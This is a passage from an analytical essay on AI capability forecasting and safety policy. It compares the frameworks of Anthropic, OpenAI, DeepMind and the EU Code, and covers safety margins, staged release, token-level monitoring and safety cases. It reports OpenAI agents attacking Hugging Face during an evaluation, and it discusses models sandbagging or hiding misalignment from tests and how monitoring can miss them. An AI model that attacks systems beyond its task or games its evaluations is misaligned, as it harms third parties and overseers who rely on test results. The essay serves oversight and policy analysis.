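Anthropic tried to use a margin but had trouble measuring it. Its first safety policy, from 2023, included a buffer meant to allow for a sixfold increase in scale. In an October 2024 entry in the policy's update log, Anthropic (2026) admitted that its techniques couldn't give confident predictions about the buffer. It had relied on observation and rough estimates, and it considered the risk minimal because capabilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as one limitation of its analysis that relevant capabilities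 might change suddenly with scale.

Developers can also build a safety margin into their safeguards. Anthropic chose what it called a "wider safety margin" for Claude Fable 5.1 because the model was better at hacking than its predecessors. This protects against an underestimate of the model's ability, but it also causes the automated filters to block some harmless requests from legitimate users.

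**Restrictions** let a developer treat different users differently. Anthropic released the same model as Fable 5.1 for everyone and as Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards, for vetted people and organisations. The prediction then depends on the filters rather than on what an anonymous attacker could do with full access. Anthropic reported that it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, meaning one of the most serious ways around the filters. Like other clean results, this one leaves open how hard the testers tried.

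**Staged release** lets developers see the outcomes of real use while few people have access. But the first users are usually the least likely to misuse the model, so a month without incidents among 200 security firms reveals little about what criminals would do. Developers also can't take back published weights, so staged release helps most with models that people access through a company's own service. Models can also be dangerous before any release, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, therefore starts the stages earlier, with sandboxes during research and close monitoring during internal use.

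**Monitoring** lets developers act on an error in the prediction after it appears. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the system the company introduced after the Hugging Face attack. Detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more expensive automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging the activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are then expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. The monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covers.

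Monitoring with a delay of an hour can interrupt an intrusion that takes days, but it is too slow when the harm is a single answer containing a dangerous instruction. It also has to be running. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports the chief scientist's account that OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model that attacked Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do. A developer that uses a capability forecast to decide which models to monitor will leave out those whose abilities it has most underestimated.

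**Triggers for retesting** have to be events that somebody would notice without running the test, such as a new checkpoint, a large fall in the price of tokens, or a public demonstration of step 5. "Retest when the agent becomes more dangerous" is useless as a trigger, because the developer would need the test to find out whether it had. Setting a calendar date for retesting also helps catch changes that nobody thought to list.

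### Margins, elicitation and retesting in current frameworks

Developers' safety frameworks contain most of these responses, in different combinations. Anthropic's policy had reached version 3.4 by July 2026. OpenAI's framework dates from April 2025, and the company announced in August 2026 that it would extend it. Google DeepMind published the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. Companies can use the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, to show that they comply with the AI Act. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document explaining how its practices fit the Code and California's frontier AI law, and OpenAI (2026) describes the company's own framework as still the foundation.

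| Framework | Safety margin | Elicitation | Retesting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No fixed size. Its recommendations for the industry call for a "strong argument" that the risk is contained | No set method. External reviewers should know how evaluations can mislead | A risk report every 3 to 6 months, with extra analyses for significantly more capable or riskier models |
| OpenAI | If a model may be sandbagging, either overcome it or use a conservative upper bound on its ability | Aims to measure the full extent of a model's capabilities | During development and before release |
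| Google DeepMind | Alert thresholds meant to give warning before a model reaches a Critical Capability Level | Scaffolding and other aids that deployed systems are likely to have | Regularly, and more often if progress makes the buffer too small |
| EU Code | Required, with allowance for weak elicitation, later improvements and safeguards that fail | State of the art, and at least equal to what the relevant attackers could do | An updated report at least every six months for a company's most capable models, with some exceptions, and sooner if something undermines the last one |

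The Code comes closest to what the validation literature requires. It ties the margin to particular sources of error, including the past accuracy of similar assessments, and asks companies to state the foreseeable conditions under which their justification would no longer hold, which is roughly a domain of applicability. However, companies choose the size of the margin themselves, and for most dangerous capabilities there is no record of past accuracy from which to calculate it.

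Anthropic has moved away from fixed rules and towards asking for a strong argument about risk. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that the company can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Asking for an argument avoids tying a decision to a test that may soon be obsolete, but it also makes the standard harder to enforce. Anthropic acknowledges that companies may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment, and would prefer outside bodies to judge whether such arguments are adequate.

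OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has firmer consequences. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release. At the Critical level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified sufficient safeguards and security controls. The provision on sandbagging is harder to apply, because setting a conservative upper bound requires some idea of how far the model could have lowered its score.

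Google DeepMind's approach links the margin to the time between tests. If the length of tasks models can complete doubles every 3.6 months, it grows about 1.8-fold in three months and 3.2-fold in six. A twofold margin would then be enough for quarterly tests but not half-yearly ones, assuming growth on the dangerous task follows the general trend.

More frequent testing also has a drawback, because hurried tests may give worse evidence than thorough ones run less often. In 2024 Anthropic lengthened its maximum interval between tests from three months to six to avoid rushed elicitation. One round of tests had finished three days late because staff were improving their methods, and some evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as taking the best of several attempts. One solution is to run quick automated tests often and use them to decide when a thorough test is due. OpenAI's framework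 similarly includes periodic "deeper dives" to check that the quick evaluations still work.

### How much proof to demand

Nobody in this dispute thinks a developer can mathematically prove a model safe. Engineers require their own models only to be accurate within a tolerance, which the National Research Council says depends on the intended use. The disagreement is over what to do when the evidence can't meet even a reasonable tolerance.

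One side points to the benefits lost by waiting. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive Amodei (2026) argues that developers can make risk very small but never zero, and that AI's benefits in medicine and elsewhere are worth pursuing. On hacking, OpenAI argues that advanced models should help defenders find and fix vulnerabilities before attackers use them. Withholding such a model from everyone would deprive defenders of that help.

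A strict standard could also stop safe models. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. A rule of "no release without proof" would have blocked the release because the tests were too weak, regardless of what the model could do.

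The other side replies that the best available prediction can still be too poor to use. In the intrusion case, a developer might find that the steady-growth rule fits the logs slightly better than the hard-step rule and adopt its prediction of 6 steps. A slightly better fit doesn't make an untested rule reliable at a thousand times the budget. Kaur compares this with medicine, where regulators once took the absence of observed side effects in small trials as evidence of safety. Disasters such as thalidomide led to a requirement for trials large enough to support claims of safety. Regulators still considered trials useful, and Kaur wants AI evaluators to draw the same lesson, relying on tests for the claims they are large enough to support and on other kinds of evidence for the rest.

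Part of the disagreement is about which number to use. Suppose the developer in the intrusion case would accept a success rate of up to 3 percent under the test conditions. Someone who considered every rate equally likely beforehand would now expect a rate of about 1.6 percent, which is acceptable. But the 95 percent upper bound is 4.9 percent, which is too high. People more worried about blocking a useful model will prefer the expected rate, and those more worried about a catastrophe will prefer the bound. Another 40 clean runs would lower the bound to 3 percent and settle the disagreement. Neither number applies at a thousand times the budget, and no amount of testing at the old budgets would settle the disagreement there.

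In that situation, how much evidence a developer needs depends on whether it is using the prediction to add or remove a precaution. Anthropic has a threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. In November 2026 it declared that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones, according to a company filing quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). The system card for Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, states that this model alone had not met it. The forecast is an extrapolation with little support by engineering standards, but weak evidence was enough because an error would lead to some unnecessary caution. Dropping a safeguard because future models were forecast to stay below the threshold would require much stronger evidence.

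METR, an outside reviewer, had already raised a similar point about earlier models. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, and also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. These judgements are compatible because an early-warning threshold is supposed to lie below the point of real danger.

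Competition makes a strict standard harder to keep. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's earlier policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. The February 2026 version dropped the unconditional promise. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others went on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. This reasoning is risky because every company can use it at once. The new policy partly guards against that by requiring approval from the board and an independent trust when a comparison with competitors plays a major part in a decision to go ahead.

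The argument also doesn't show that a company can never wait. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on November 30, 2026, so that its safety measures could keep up. Amodei still opposes stopping development altogether, which he considers infeasible and undesirable.

The strongest reason for a flexible standard is that decisions differ in how easily a developer can reverse them. Weak evidence may justify giving 200 security firms monitored access for a month, because the developer can withdraw that access. The same evidence is a poor basis for publishing the weights, because the developer can't recall them.

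### Combining weak evidence in a safety case

If no single test can support a release, a safety case might, by combining several kinds of evidence in a structured argument. It begins with a claim, such as "this system will not cause a catastrophe in this use", divides it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. Other safety-critical industries already use safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any training run that uses reinforcement learning on a frontier model. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a full safety case. OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" because each level of AI capability brings new complexity, which makes it hard to match the rigor of aviation or nuclear power.

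Anthropic's *Risk Report* contains a real example. Its argument about misaligned models, which pursue goals that their developers didn't intend, has eight main claims. One is that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour in general, and still unknown to Anthropic, is very unlikely. Four lines of evidence support it:

| Evidence | Anthropic's judgement of such misalignment |
|---|---|
| Experience with its earlier models | Unlikely |
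| Experiments with training processes designed to go wrong | Somewhat unlikely |
| The training that these models actually received | Somewhat unlikely |
| The alignment assessment of these models | Unlikely |

None of the four pieces of evidence would justify "very unlikely" alone. But if they are independent, their effects multiply. If each one cut the odds to a third, all four together would cut them to 1/81 of their original value.

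Different lines of evidence can depend on the same assumption. Experience with earlier models is reassuring only if Anthropic would have noticed severe misalignment in them, and the alignment assessment of the new models also depends on Anthropic's ability to notice it. If models can hide misalignment from tests, both lines of evidence are weak. Anthropic lists this as a limitation, noting that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes. Claude's review of the risk assessment, also included in the report, can find mistakes in the reasoning but isn't independent evidence that Claude is trustworthy.

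Kaur states the objection mathematically. Suppose a model detects that it is being tested and follows a single policy for its behavior from then on. Every later result then reflects that policy. Under a theorem called the data processing inequality, processing a signal cannot add information that the signal didn't contain, so all the tests together can reveal no more about the model's real nature than the policy does.

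Safeguards can share an assumption with capability tests as well. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that its agent can carry out an attack and a 5 percent chance that monitoring would miss it. If the two are independent, the chance of an undetected attack is at most

0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005

or half a percent. But if the developer monitors only the agents that it considers dangerous, an underestimate of the agent's ability also switches off the monitoring. The second number is then close to 1 in exactly the cases that matter, and the risk is close to 10 percent. OpenAI made this kind of mistake before the attack on Hugging Face.

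A well-built safety case makes such dependencies easier to find, because a critic can check which claims would fail if a given assumption were false. In the intrusion case, the evidence from a written hacking exam and from a second simulated network would depend on the agent having tried to succeed. A hard limit on how many tokens each account can use would work without that assumption, but it would depend on attackers being unable to open many accounts.
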